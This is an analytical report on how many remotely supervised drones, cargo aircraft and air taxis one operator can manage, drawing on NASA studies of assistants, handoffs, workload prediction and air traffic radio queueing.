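Every message from an assistant takes time to read. If an assistant sent one message per drone every five minutes, and each took five seconds to read and understand, messages would take up 7 percent of the operator's time with four drones and 67 percent with 40. The higher figure is close to the level at which performance fell in earlier research on supervisory control.

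NASA has not shown this kind of overload. In the wildfire simulation, several messages per trial did not raise workload, and eight pilots liked having the assistant's chat separate from the one for mission personnel. Langley's operators complained about nuisance alerts, but the alerts came from the ground control station, not an assistant. Nobody has published a test of the Ames assistant with a fleet large enough for its messages to compete with each other.

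Some evidence suggests that checking an assistant's recommendations takes time. In the airliner experiment, operators took longer to send a revised flight plan when they had the teaming features, even if they accepted the recommendation unchanged. They may have been reading the reasons, as intended. In the wildfire simulation, pilots who previewed the recommended play spent seven or eight seconds on average before carrying it out. Several wanted the assistant to give its reasons without being asked, which would save typing but lengthen every message. Shively acknowledges that too much explanation overloads the operator and too little leaves them confused or misinformed.

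Eight seconds of checking is a small part of the six minutes available to save a drone, but the time would add up if an airspace closure affected much of a large fleet.

Misplaced trust is harder to judge from NASA's data. Nine of the ten wildfire pilots followed the assistant's recommendations in both assisted trials, and the tenth acted before one arrived. Half the pilots carried out the first play without previewing it. But every recommendation suited the scripted problem, so the results cannot show how many pilots would have noticed a wrong one. Outside the Ames work, operators in one of the older combat drone studies did accept bad proposals from software that was usually right.

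An assistant could also miss a problem. One wildfire pilot said its reminders "made sure I didn't miss anything", which suggests the pilot was relying on it to monitor the drones. If it had not warned the pilots of the battery fault, they would probably have done no better than without it, when two of ten acted on the fault. They might have done worse, because pilots who know they have no assistant have more reason to check the batteries themselves. This is conjecture, but it would be easy to test by adding a trial in which the warning fails to appear.

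### Assistants built on language models

The wildfire assistant worked from a script. A language model could let operators give instructions and ask questions in their own words. *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution* (Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan, 2026) describes a proof of concept from the software company Stottler Henke, in which a language model converts an operator's plain-English command into structured instructions. Existing autopilot software can then carry out these instructions on several drones under human supervision.

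An operator could then say "bring back the one with the weak battery and give its route to the nearest drone" instead of finding two plays in a menu. Structured instructions also let ordinary software reject an impossible altitude or a nonexistent drone. A valid instruction that sends home the wrong drone would be harder to catch. The operator would have to read each instruction back before approving it, which could use up some of the time saved. A model could also give a convincing explanation for a poor recommendation, which would make misplaced trust more likely.

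As of December 2026, NASA does not appear to have published an operator test of a language-model assistant for m:N operations. Its contractor Aptima uses a customized language model to speed up its review of research, not to assist operators. In 2026, NASA's *Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Laboratory* page listed the lab's current research as collision avoidance and work with Wisk on sharing aircraft among several operators. It listed no project on an assistant for operators.

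## What changes when several operators share the aircraft?

A colleague can relieve a busy operator by taking over some of the aircraft, which an assistant can't do. In a 1:N operation, the operator keeps all N aircraft whatever happens, so N has to be small enough for one person to manage even in the most difficult few minutes. In an m:N operation, aircraft can move from an operator who is struggling to one who isn't, so each operator can supervise more aircraft in ordinary conditions.

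*A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* notes that adding aircraft generally affects workload and situation awareness, but that NASA's working group attributed these effects to the number of exceptions needing a person's attention. Exceptions tend to come in bursts, and a team helps during those bursts. Suppose each of two operators is overloaded 10 percent of the time. If their overloads are independent, both are overloaded at once only 1 percent of the time. A storm over both fleets removes most of that advantage, so sharing should help more with a failing battery than with bad weather.

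Transferring an aircraft to another operator also takes time. Suppose a closure blocks four of one operator's drones and each takes 40 seconds to reroute, so the operator working alone finishes in 160 seconds. If the operator gives two drones to a colleague, each transfer might take 15 seconds, and the colleague might need another 15 seconds to understand each drone's situation. The operator then finishes after 110 seconds, and the colleague, who starts after the first transfer, finishes after 125. The team finishes 35 seconds sooner but does 220 seconds of work instead of 160. If transferring each drone and understanding its situation took 30 seconds each, the colleague would finish after 170 seconds, 10 seconds later than if the operator had kept all four.

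The Israeli experiments with military drone operators found a similar trade-off. One operator seemed to do better than a team when the tasks were similar or the areas of interest overlapped, because a team had to coordinate. In all other cases, the team did better. Ames researchers also worked with American and Israeli military researchers on team control. *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) explored how sensor tools and plays affected team control.

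### Three ways to divide the aircraft

The most familiar arrangement is fixed assignment, in which one operator keeps an aircraft from takeoff to landing, as an airline crew does. Handoffs happen only when someone is overloaded. Wolter and Davikoff, in *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, point out two drawbacks. The company has to find flights that begin and end within one operator's shift. If those flights are in different regions, the operator also has to follow the weather, routes and traffic in each, which may reduce how many aircraft they can manage.

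A second arrangement is a shared pool, where the team takes on tasks as they arise and no aircraft is permanently assigned to one person. This makes the best use of spare attention, but two people may act on the same problem, or each may assume that the other has it. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes a shared task list, developed with the US Air Force, that addresses these risks. The list shows the whole team each task's priority, how recent it is, who has it and whether it is complete. This can prevent duplicated work, but whoever takes a task still needs to find out what the aircraft is doing.

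In the third arrangement, aircraft pass between specialists. One operator handles aircraft on the ground, another near the airport, and a third en route. Each specialist works in a limited set of places and knows the local conditions. However, every flight includes several planned handoffs.

Those handoffs take a larger share of operator time on short flights. An aircraft that passes from ground to terminal to en route, and then back through terminal to ground, is handed off four times. With five aircraft per operator, a one-hour flight has 12 minutes of operator time. If each handoff takes a minute of both operators' attention, the four handoffs use eight of those minutes. On a three-hour flight, they would use eight of 36. Specialists therefore look better suited to long cargo flights than to short air taxi trips, unless automation makes the handoffs very quick.

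Ames combined these arrangements in its delivery simulations. Each "tactical operator" had a fixed set of drones, and a fleet area manager supervised several operators. Adding handoffs lets a team keep each operator responsible for specific drones in quiet periods and share the work in busy ones. In *sUAS Ground Control Station Capabilities Impact on Fleet Management*, Saephan, Sadler and colleagues also expected several operators to share large drone fleets, and stressed that the operators would need enough situation awareness to change a mission when something unexpected happened.

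### Who should take an aircraft, and which one?

Wolter and Davikoff's findings come from a tabletop study, a structured discussion of imaginary scenarios, which Ames held by video in May 2022 as part of its research on uncrewed cargo planes. The 13 experts were three commercial pilots, three remote pilots, a dispatcher and six air traffic controllers. Over eight days, they discussed 25 scenarios in which one person was responsible for several aircraft the size of a Cessna 208 or a small regional airliner. The researchers designed only two scenarios around handoffs, but handoffs came up in nearly all 25.

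In one scenario, a pilot had three aircraft in the same region. One was beginning its approach to a major airport, another was 50 nautical miles from a small municipal airport, and the third had just departed. One of them met a developing storm. If rerouting it and talking to controllers became too much work, the pilot had to decide which aircraft to hand off.

Pilots mostly said they would keep the aircraft with the problem and hand over a normal one. A colleague can understand a routine flight quickly, but explaining a developing emergency takes time the pilot may not have. They made an exception for busy airspace. An aircraft approaching a major airport needs frequent instructions even when nothing is wrong, so it may be safer to keep that one and hand over a troubled aircraft cruising in quiet airspace.

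The experts wanted the receiving pilot to know the aircraft's condition and the local airspace, and to have capacity for more work. They imagined seating pilots in "pods" by region, and perhaps by phase of flight, so that a pilot could watch an aircraft over a colleague's shoulder before taking it. For unplanned handoffs, software could estimate each pilot's workload and list the best candidates. A candidate could review the flight before accepting it.

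The list would be useful only if the workload estimates were accurate. The experts suggested that software could calculate workload from the state of the aircraft and airspace, or that pilots could enter it themselves. An overloaded pilot may be too busy to enter anything, and a calculated estimate may not reflect how well that particular pilot is coping. Letting the receiving pilot review a flight is also sensible, but it lengthens the handoff, and if that pilot refuses, the overloaded pilot must return to the list.

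The experts gave little support to keeping a supervisor or standby pilots free for emergencies, because they thought it would waste people. But a team needs spare capacity somewhere. If each pilot can manage at most five aircraft, a team of five can manage 20 either by giving four pilots five each and keeping the fifth on standby, or by giving every pilot four. Both teams have room for five more aircraft when everyone is available, but spreading the reserve keeps every pilot involved and familiar with the traffic. If all five pilots already have five aircraft each, a handoff only moves the overload to someone else.

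The experts suggested that a colleague could temporarily take over a demanding task, such as communication, while the original pilot kept the aircraft. Dispatchers could also warn pilots of approaching weather or runway changes so that they could hand over aircraft before becoming too busy. This would avoid some of the worst handoffs, in which an overloaded pilot has little time to explain the situation.

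The experts preferred planned handoffs to happen at quiet points in the flight. They also proposed checklists that software would fill in with the aircraft's position, altitude, speed, clearances, faults and nearby traffic. Pilots would still have to verify each item. Running notes on significant events could give the new pilot details that a list of current values would leave out, such as a fault that had appeared twice and cleared itself.

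They disagreed more about overlapping handoffs, and they reached no consensus on when legal responsibility should pass from one pilot to the other. If the incoming pilot watches before taking control and the outgoing pilot watches afterwards, each can catch the other's mistakes. But two people then attend to one aircraft, so the team can manage fewer aircraft. A company would also have to settle when responsibility passes before using overlapping handoffs, or each pilot might believe the other was in charge.

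Wolter and Davikoff conclude that the discussions support m:N operations as a viable path toward full autonomy. The discussions worked well for finding gaps in procedures, and the agreement between pilots and controllers is useful. But nobody had to hand over an aircraft while a storm approached, so the conclusion about viability rests on the judgment of experts who were asked to imagine good tools and interfaces.

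### A tool for handing over drones

Ames tested handoffs in a simulation with pilots in 2022. In *Streamlining Tactical Operator Handoffs During Multi-Vehicle Applications*, Chandarana, Sadler and colleagues compared a manual method with an assisted one. With the assisted method, pilots could easily select and group aircraft for a handoff, whether all, some or none of them had a contingency. The researchers also varied the number of contingencies to see how workload affected pilots' use of handoffs.

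Pilots handed over aircraft more often when there were more contingencies and when they had the assisted tool. The first result suggests that they used handoffs to manage their workload, as intended. The second suggests that the effort of a handoff discourages pilots from making one. A pilot who needs help may keep an aircraft because handing it over is more trouble than dealing with it, so the interface partly determines how much a team shares the work.

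More handoffs aren't necessarily better. If a pilot can hand off a drone with one click, an overloaded pilot may do so to save a few seconds, even when it takes up half a minute of a colleague's time. A company choosing a handoff tool should therefore consider how long the whole team takes to resolve a contingency, as well as the first pilot's workload.

The tool also made pilots more comfortable, and they felt they could take longer to resolve contingencies. This may improve their decisions if they were rushing before. It could also be dangerous if they take longer than the situation allows, such as when a drone is three minutes from a closed area. The deadline for each aircraft should probably stay visible during a handoff.

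Pilots successfully completed secondary tasks even during contingencies, so they had some attention to spare, though not necessarily because of the handoff tool.

### Predicting when an operator needs help

If software could detect that an operator was becoming overloaded, it could suggest a handoff before the operator had to ask. Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson took a first step toward this in their 2023 paper *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, using data from the earlier Ames delivery simulation in which pilots gave spoken commands to a researcher.

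Twelve pilots took part, but the team changed the scenarios after the first two pilots, so the model uses data from only the other ten. Each pilot supervised 12 drones in four trials of about 15 minutes. Each trial had two closures, each affecting either two or four drones. The pilots filled in the NASA-TLX questionnaire after every trial.

The researchers built the model to predict whether a pilot's rating was high or low. They divided each type of rating at its median, and did the same with measures such as the pilot's response time and number of uploads of new instructions. They then used a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups of points. If slow first uploads usually went with high mental demand, for example, the boundary would put slow uploads on the "high" side.

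To test a model, they split the data into equal parts, trained it on all but one part and checked its predictions on the part they had held back. They repeated this until each part had served as the test, and then did the whole procedure again with 100 different random splits. Physical demand and self-rated performance varied too little between pilots to be worth predicting. These were the best results for the other four ratings:

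| Rating | Measures used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Number of drones affected, time to first upload | 76.3% |
| Mental demand | Number of uploads, initial response time, time to first upload | 74.7% |
| Time pressure | Number of uploads, time to first upload | 65.6% |
| Frustration | Number of uploads, initial response time, time to first upload | 64.3% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, so the models captured a real pattern or nearly did. All four include the time to the first upload, but only the model for effort includes the number of affected drones. Chandarana and colleagues suggest that the first upload takes longer when a pilot needs more time to shift attention to the problem. This fits the earlier research on combat drones.

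The accuracy is probably somewhat too high. The researchers tried all 127 combinations of the seven measures with nine ways of splitting the data, which makes 1,143 versions for each rating. The best of so many will partly reflect quirks of these ten pilots. The random splits could also put one pilot's trials in both the training and test data. A model may then learn that a particular pilot is slow and gives high ratings, which wouldn't help it predict a new pilot's ratings. Holding back all of one pilot's trials at a time would be a fairer test.

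The researchers may also have made prediction harder by leaving closures where terrain complicated the detour out of the model. One of the two closures in every trial was of this kind, and the pilot's workload rating covered the whole 15-minute trial, so the model had to predict that rating from the easier closure alone. The terrain closures were awkward even with automation, because the software's suggested routes ignored the altitude changes that some drones needed.

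The data also came from pilots who each managed 12 drones and had no colleague to hand them to. Each pilot did share the work with a researcher at the controls, and both filled in the workload questionnaire, but the published models use only the pilot's ratings. The models don't include how busy a receiving operator would be, information a system would need before recommending a handoff.

Chandarana and colleagues hope eventually to run such models in real time and suggest temporary handoffs when workload becomes critical. Timing will be difficult because the number of uploads is known only after the pilot has finished, and a slow first upload reveals trouble only once the pilot is already late. A useful warning would have to come earlier, perhaps based on the number of drones heading toward a closure and the time left before they reach it.

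### Which jobs would experts give to automation?

Operators can also reduce their load by giving tasks to software instead of a colleague. For the 2024 study *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked ten people who had flown drones for 10 to 800 hours how they would choose between software and a colleague. The researchers came from three universities and Langley.

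The participants watched videos of simulated deliveries in a suburb based on Waco, Texas, once with six drones and once with 12. The videos covered five stages of a delivery. For each stage, participants rated who should do the task on a scale from 0 (a person) to 100 (automation). They used the same scale to rate whether the operator or the automation should decide who does the task.

| Stage | Who should do the task | Who should assign it | Was trust related to who should do it? |
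|---|---|---|---|
| Planning before departure | 70 | 52 | No |
| Route planning | 69 | 62 | No |
| Departure and flight | 84 | 80 | Yes |
| Delivery | 66 | 77 | Yes |
| Return | 84 | 90 | Yes |

On average, the experts favored automation for every task. The preference was statistically significant for all except delivery, which requires someone to check that the surroundings are safe. They were also happy to let software assign the later tasks, but not the planning. In their comments, they described automation as quick, precise and suited to repetitive work such as checking batteries. Those who preferred manual control wanted a person to protect safety and judge which steps were easy enough to automate.

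Experts who trusted automation more were more willing to let it handle the three stages after takeoff. Neither workload nor self-confidence was significantly related to their choices at any stage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that trust mattered more after takeoff because mistakes then have more serious consequences and leave less time to recover.

Each of the ten experts answered twice, and the statistical tests treated the resulting 20 answers per stage as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The researchers also tested 30 relationships, covering three factors, five stages and two kinds of choice, so one or two would probably appear significant by chance. Four were significant, all involving trust, and the one for departure and flight was strong. A link between trust and using automation is believable and agrees with earlier research, but its strength at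 each stage is uncertain.

The direction of the link is also uncertain. Participants rated their trust just after choosing who should do each task, so both answers may reflect the same general liking for automation. To test whether trust changes people's choices, researchers would have to alter that trust, for example by showing some participants software that makes mistakes.

The study provides much less evidence about workload and self-confidence. Zhang and colleagues calculated that its analyses had only an 11 to 67 percent chance of detecting effects of the size they observed. Average workload rose from 8.8 with six drones to 10.3 with 12, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.061). Participants only watched the drones, and some already found six overwhelming. One said that "four is the cutoff". Workload would be more likely to affect people's choices in a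 study that compared two drones with 12 and required participants to do the work.

A task given to automation can be returned to a person for short periods. Zhang and colleagues cite a flight simulation in which some participants took over engine monitoring for ten minutes midway through the session, while others left it to automation throughout. Those who had monitored the engines themselves later caught significantly more of the automation's errors. Occasionally returning work to an operator who has little to do might keep them ready for a handoff, though it would use up some of the time that automation had saved.

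### Team size, roles and training

Coordination can become harder as a team grows. If any operator may hand an aircraft to any other, a team of m operators has m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs, so two operators form one pair, five form 10 and ten form 45. Most pairs will seldom need to talk, but each operator has to know who is available and who has which aircraft. Dividing a large team by region reduces the number of likely pairs, but leaves fewer people to call on in a regional storm.

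*Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) used a desktop simulation to study how multi-aircraft operations become more complex when operators have to coordinate the aircraft among themselves. Comparing crew sizes as well as numbers of aircraft matters because a single operator and a team can have the same ratio of operators to aircraft. One operator with two aircraft and three operators with six both have a ratio of 1:2, but only the team can share work and has to coordinate.

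Marshall, Sanderson and Neal (2023) say in *A Multi-Method Approach To Work Design for Crew* that nobody yet knows how a crew flying several aircraft should divide the work. They propose analyzing what the work requires, building computer models of different arrangements, and then testing people in simulations. Researchers can use the models to rule out poor arrangements with few resources, and the simulations to find misunderstandings that a model leaves out. Neal and Sanderson also took part in the University of Queensland's *Designing work roles for crew operating multiple unmanned aircraft*, a project that ran from 2021 to 2025 and aimed to produce recommendations on crew roles.

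For *Personnel Selection, Roles, and Training for sUAS* (Scheff, Sadler and colleagues, 2025), NASA's working group on small drones drew on the practices of the US military, the Denver police, and fire departments in Los Angeles and York County, Virginia. People from the FAA, drone companies and the Los Angeles Fire Department helped write the paper. Scheff and colleagues argue that managing several drones takes an understanding of workload and crew coordination as well as technical skill, and that the industry needs standard approaches to selection, roles and training.

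Their recommendations cover classroom, simulator and flight training followed by continuing practice, as well as scheduling, fatigue and standard procedures. They include crew resource management under both training and the organization of m:N teams. Airlines use it to teach crews to share work, communicate clearly and challenge each other's mistakes. Remote operators would need the same skills for handoffs, and would have to practice asking for help early, giving a short and complete briefing, and refusing an aircraft when they have no capacity for it.

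The team arrangement affects what people have to learn. A specialist in departures needs fewer skills than someone who follows a flight from takeoff to landing, but the company must have the right specialists on every shift. In a shared pool, everyone needs to know nearly every task. Cross-training specialists would restore some flexibility, although people who seldom practice a second role may be slow when they have to fill it in an emergency.

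NASA's broader m:N working group was still developing guidance on these choices in 2026. One subgroup was studying best practices for roles, task allocation and handoffs in remote crews, according to Urban Air Mobility News. DRONELIFE reported that the subgroup would work on a white paper at the group's March meeting.

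## Why does talking to air traffic control limit the ratio for cargo aircraft and air taxis?

Small delivery drones coordinate their flights through software, so their operators rarely need to speak to air traffic controllers. Cargo aircraft and air taxis have to share airspace with airliners and private planes, where controllers direct traffic mostly by radio and expect prompt answers. An operator supervising three of these aircraft may have to answer three controllers at once, even if automation does all the flying.

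According to Lacher, larger uncrewed aircraft mostly fly under instrument flight rules (IFR), the procedures that airliners use. The pilot needs a controller's permission (clearance) for the route and altitude, and the controller keeps the aircraft apart from other IFR traffic. Under visual flight rules (VFR), pilots avoid other aircraft by looking out for them, and in some airspace they don't have to talk to a controller. An operator on the ground can't look out for other aircraft and relies on a detect-and-avoid system instead, so the controller provides an additional layer of safety.

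In a typical exchange, the pilot makes a request, the controller replies with a clearance, and the pilot reads the clearance back so that the controller can catch mistakes. Each controller handles one block of airspace, called a sector, usually on its own frequency. Only one person can speak on a frequency at a time. Controllers on different frequencies cannot hear each other's conversations, so one may call an operator who is already talking to another.

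The experts whose ideas Lacher compiled worried that an operator supervising several aircraft would confuse one aircraft or controller with another. They also asked whether slow replies would force controllers to leave larger gaps between flights. If so, one company's overloaded operator would delay other companies' flights in the sector.

### What pilots and controllers expected

In NASA's cargo research, Pathfinding for Airspace with Autonomous Vehicles, researchers looked for ways to bring remotely piloted freight aircraft into ordinary traffic with little change to controllers' work. In the first three of four tabletop exercises, they examined how early uncrewed cargo flights would affect controllers, identifying hazards and comparing the risks before and after possible safeguards. The fourth, in May 2022, dealt mainly with one pilot supervising several aircraft, and also produced the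 advice on handoffs.

In the tabletop exercise reported in *Pathfinding for Airspace with Autonomous Vehicles (PAAV) Tabletop 4 Final Report* (Wolter, Davikoff and Rorie, 2023), the pilots and the dispatcher among the 13 experts worked through the scenarios first. The controllers then reviewed their ideas, and everyone met on the last day to discuss the disagreements. This let controllers object to proposals that would help pilots by making more work for controllers.

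In one scenario, a remote pilot has three cargo aircraft in three neighboring sectors, and calls from their controllers can overlap. The pilot asks to descend the first aircraft, and the controller clears it to 11,000 feet. While the pilot is reading this back, another controller clears the second aircraft to 10,000 feet. The pilot has to answer that controller, then enter both altitudes without swapping them. Meanwhile, the third aircraft is climbing and needs to change frequency. As its new controller finishes warning the pilot about crossing traffic, the second aircraft's controller calls again with an arrival route.

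All three flights in this scenario are routine, and each call would be easy for a pilot with one aircraft. Wolter and colleagues conclude that communication is probably the biggest limit on the number of aircraft per pilot. The pilots thought they could manage radio calls for a few aircraft on one frequency, but with several frequencies they doubted that they would hear every message or reply on the right one.

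The exercise also assumed that the pilot's voice would travel over the command link to the aircraft, which would relay it to the controller, so losing the link would cut off the pilot's contact with the controller as well as control of the aircraft. In one scenario, the pilot had to telephone the control center and explain what the aircraft would do next. Pilots thought a lost link might briefly reduce their work, because they could do little for that aircraft, but several links returning together could cause a surge in work.

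The experts suggested these maximum ratios:

| Situation | Pilots to aircraft |
|---|---|
| On the ground | 1:1 |
| Terminal area, close to an airport | 1:1 |
| Missed approach or diversion | 1:1 |
| Approach airspace around the busiest airports | 1:2 or 1:3 |
| Aircraft in different airspaces, on several frequencies | 1:2 or 1:3 |
| Approach | 2:5 |
| Cruise, if communication problems are solved | 1:5, 1:7 or 1:10 |

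The rows overlap, so they are not a consistent set of rules. An aircraft approaching a busy airport could fall under 1:1, 1:3 or 2:5. The three cruise figures came from three participants, and the exercise involved no flying. The pattern is still informative because the experts allowed large fleets only where controllers seldom call, and even there they assumed that the communication problem had been solved.

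### How much time the radio takes

Ames measured the radio work in a September 2022 simulation. Twelve licensed pilots each managed four or twelve air taxis flying between San Jose and San Francisco. They communicated with controllers by voice, by data link (digital text messages), or by both. A northbound flight required seven calls: one to request departure, two to request passage through controlled airspace, one to request arrival, and three to report leaving a controller's airspace.

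With twelve aircraft, the pilots rated their workload near the top of the NASA-TLX scale. They commonly made mistakes such as using the wrong call sign or frequency with both four and twelve aircraft. They answered fastest but made the most errors when using voice. Workload did not differ significantly between voice, data link and a mixture of the two.

Saephan and Sadler, both of Ames, used the voice recordings in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* to estimate how the load would grow as the number of aircraft rose from four to twelve. Unlike the basic neglect-time formula, a queueing model also estimates how long tasks wait.

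Their version, which mathematicians call an M/M/1 queue, has a single operator. It assumes that tasks arrive at random, that the time each task takes also varies at random, and that any number of tasks can wait in line. Two formulas then give the operator's utilization and the average wait before a task gets attention:

**utilization = tasks arriving per minute × minutes per task**

**average wait = minutes per task × utilization / (1 − utilization)**

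Suppose each aircraft needs one minute of attention every six minutes on average. Three aircraft keep the operator busy 50 percent of the time, and five do so 83 percent of the time. The average wait is 1 × 0.5 / 0.5, or one minute, with three aircraft, and 1 × 0.83 / 0.17, or five minutes, with five. Adding two aircraft increases the work by two-thirds but makes the wait five times as long, because a busier operator has less spare time to clear a backlog before the next task arrives. With six aircraft, the operator is busy 100 percent of the time, and the queue in the formula grows forever.

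The formula behind these figures assumes an endless supply of new tasks, but in a small fleet, an aircraft already waiting for help may not generate another. If each aircraft needs nothing for an average of five minutes after the operator finishes with it, and generates no new tasks while it waits, the average wait would be about 23 seconds with three aircraft and one minute with five. The wait still grows faster than the fleet, but the five-minute figure is much too high in that case. It is more realistic if aircraft keep generating tasks while earlier ones wait, as they do when they fly on toward the next reporting point.

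### Four to twelve air taxis

In Saephan and Sadler's model, a task arrives when an air taxi passes a point where the pilot must call a controller. Service starts when the pilot presses the button to talk. It ends when the pilot finishes reading back the clearance or, if the pilot is reporting that the aircraft is leaving an airspace, when the controller finishes acknowledging the report.

The researchers timed 1,075 of these exchanges. With four aircraft, a departure request took about 20 seconds and a report of leaving an airspace took about 10. Overall, calls were slightly shorter when pilots had more aircraft, averaging 14.6 seconds with four and 13.6 with twelve. Radio calls in the earlier detect-and-avoid experiment also got shorter, from 8.6 seconds with one aircraft to 7.9 with five. Saephan and Sadler used that trend to estimate call lengths for fleets of five to eleven air taxis.

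They then simulated 1,000 half-hour periods for each fleet size, starting the aircraft at random places along the route. The simulated pilot took calls in the order they arrived, without pausing between them. Each aircraft that landed asked to depart again immediately, which kept the number in the air constant. The table's call counts are calculated from the published call rates, and the other figures are the researchers' averages.

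| Aircraft | Calls in 30 minutes | Utilization | Average wait | Longest queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35 | 28% | 5.8 s | 1.4 calls |
| 6 | 52 | 42% | 10.4 s | 2.1 calls |
| 8 | 70 | 55% | 17.5 s | 2.9 calls |
| 10 | 87 | 68% | 29.5 s | 3.9 calls |
| 12 | 105 | 80% | 56.3 s | 5.3 calls |

Tripling the fleet from four to twelve aircraft tripled the number of calls but made the average wait almost ten times as long. An air taxi flying at 100 knots covers about 1.6 nautical miles during a 56-second wait, so it could reach the edge of a controller's airspace before its pilot had asked for permission to enter. The pilot talked for at most 59 seconds without a break in one sample run with four aircraft, but for eleven and a half minutes in a run with twelve.

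Average utilization can be low even when calls bunch together. Among runs with the same number of aircraft, those with the lowest utilization often had some of the longest queues, because many calls came close together and long silences followed. Spreading out departures could therefore help an operator without reducing the number of calls.

The waits in the table are less certain than the utilization figures. Saephan and Sadler calculated them from the M/M/1 formula, which assumes that the standard deviation of call lengths equals their average. The real calls varied less. With twelve aircraft, their standard deviation was 4.9 seconds, about a third of the average. A standard correction for this would reduce the 56-second wait to about 32 seconds, and the 5.8-second wait with four aircraft to about 3.4 seconds.

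The assumption that pilots switch instantly between calls, by contrast, makes the estimated waits too short. Saephan and Sadler call it unrealistic and recommend measuring the real delay. If a pilot needed three seconds to find the next aircraft and remember what to ask for, utilization would rise from 28 to 34 percent with four aircraft, but from 80 to 98 percent with twelve. At 98 percent, even calls of uniform length would produce waits of several minutes. Twelve aircraft therefore look unmanageable by voice, whichever formula is used for the wait.

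The number of aircraft one operator could manage is less certain. Saephan and Sadler note that utilization with six to ten aircraft falls between 40 and 70 percent, the range in which earlier research found that people supervising several vehicles performed well, but they caution that this range may not apply to this kind of work. Their figure also counts only routine calls that the pilot starts. A real operator would also have to monitor the aircraft, deal with faults and answer controllers who call with new instructions. An operator who spends 68 percent of the time on routine calls has only 32 percent left for these other tasks.

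A limit based on time also doesn't account for pilots who have time to make their calls but confuse their aircraft. In the original experiment, pilots with four aircraft spent less than a third of their time on the radio by the model's estimate, yet they often used the wrong call sign or frequency.

### One supervisor and three aircraft over the Bay Area

In July 2026, Wisk announced that it had completed a simulation with NASA in which one person on the ground supervised three autonomous air taxis. Erick Corona, Wisk's head of system and operations integration, said the company had not previously tested this ratio with NASA in such a realistic and demanding setting (AIN, 2026).

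The test linked Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View with Future Flight Central, a full-scale airport control tower simulator at Ames with a 360-degree view. The simulated aircraft flew fixed IFR routes among conventional traffic between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, about 30 nautical miles apart. Real controllers spoke to Wisk's supervisors during routine flights and during contingencies that Wisk and NASA had designed together. Ryan reports that the controllers used their existing procedures.

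This makes the test more relevant to air taxis than most of NASA's earlier experiments. The Ames detect-and-avoid experiment also gave pilots three aircraft and a controller to talk to, but those pilots steered military drones around traffic themselves. Wisk's aircraft navigated on their own, while the supervisor oversaw them and coordinated with controllers.

The researchers measured supervisors' response times to calls, the length of task delays, situation awareness, and workload on the NASA-TLX and Bedford scales. Response time matters most when several controllers call at once, because a supervisor could report a comfortable workload while a controller waits for a reply. Wisk's *Optimizing Human-System Interaction* reports that the company's own simulator tests also count errors and track eye movements and heart rate.

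Wisk says the simulation "substantiates the feasibility" of one supervisor for three aircraft, but its announcement contains no response times, workload scores or error counts. It also omits the number of supervisors and runs, and what result would have counted as a failure. As of December 2026, NASA does not appear to have published its own results. *NASA, Boeing's Wisk Aero Make Self-Flying Aircraft Breakthrough* (Daleo, 2026) attributes the claim of a breakthrough to Wisk.

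The announcement shows that the two organizations could connect their simulators, put one supervisor in charge of three aircraft and finish the planned scenarios with live controllers. They can use this setup to test the ratio repeatedly. Judging whether the ratio is safe requires knowing what happened during the scenarios, because a supervisor might have completed every flight while missing calls, confusing call signs or relying on a patient controller to repeat instructions.

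Useful results would let readers compare the same supervisors with one aircraft and with three, and would include the slowest responses as well as the average and what happened when two aircraft had problems at the same time. As with the detect-and-avoid experiment, a limited number of runs without a failure would rule out only fairly common failures.

The queueing model gives some reason to expect that one supervisor could manage three aircraft in routine conditions. If the Bay Area routes needed calls as often as the route in the 2022 experiment, the radio would take up about a fifth of the supervisor's time. The contingencies are therefore the more informative part of the test, and published numbers on them would be the most valuable.

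### Digital messages in place of voice

Data link is the most direct remedy. A message stays on the screen until the operator can read it, and two messages can arrive at once without blocking each other. Lacher's white paper includes digital communication among the improvements that m:N operations would probably need. An air taxi company cannot make the change alone, because air traffic control also needs the equipment and procedures.

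The pilots and controllers in the cargo tabletop liked data link for requests that could wait. The pilots preferred voice for instructions to climb or descend immediately. They pointed out that messages relayed through the aircraft might arrive late and that an operator could type the wrong value. Pilots also learn about nearby traffic by overhearing other calls on a shared frequency, and would lose this information if everyone sent private messages. Controllers worried that they would lose the chance to explain an instruction in a few added words.

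Mixing voice and text would keep some of the benefits of each, but in an older NASA study of airliner crews, *Re-examination of Mixed media Communication*, voice exchanges took longer in the mixed system when messages came close together. An operator with several aircraft would also most need relief at those times.

The 2022 Ames experiment is more discouraging, since neither data link nor the mixture significantly reduced workload. With twelve aircraft, workload ratings were so close to the maximum that a difference might not have shown up, but with four aircraft there was more room for a difference to appear. Perhaps most of the effort lies in working out which aircraft needs which clearance, which the operator has to do even when messages are sent as text. Data link may still be worthwhile for reducing errors, which were most frequent with voice.

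The tabletop pilots suggested reducing the remaining effort with software that would listen to the controller, identify the aircraft and draft a reply for the pilot to approve. If checking and approving a reply took five seconds, twelve air taxis each making the same number of calls would occupy the operator 29 percent of the time, about as much as four do by voice. The operator would also have to catch the software's mistakes. Lacher's experts doubted that speech recognition alone would give an operator enough awareness of the situation to respond appropriately.

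### Flying without a controller's help

Most of Lacher's white paper is about ways to avoid conversations with air traffic control altogether. It presents these as ideas for further study and states that they are neither a consensus of the working group nor NASA recommendations.

The central proposal is for uncrewed aircraft to operate like VFR flights, with technology replacing the pilot's eyesight. Satellite navigation would keep the aircraft on course, shared flight plans would prevent many conflicts in advance, and detect-and-avoid systems would handle the remaining ones. The operator would be responsible for staying clear of other traffic and would not need routine contact with a controller. These flights would begin in airspace where VFR pilots already fly independently.

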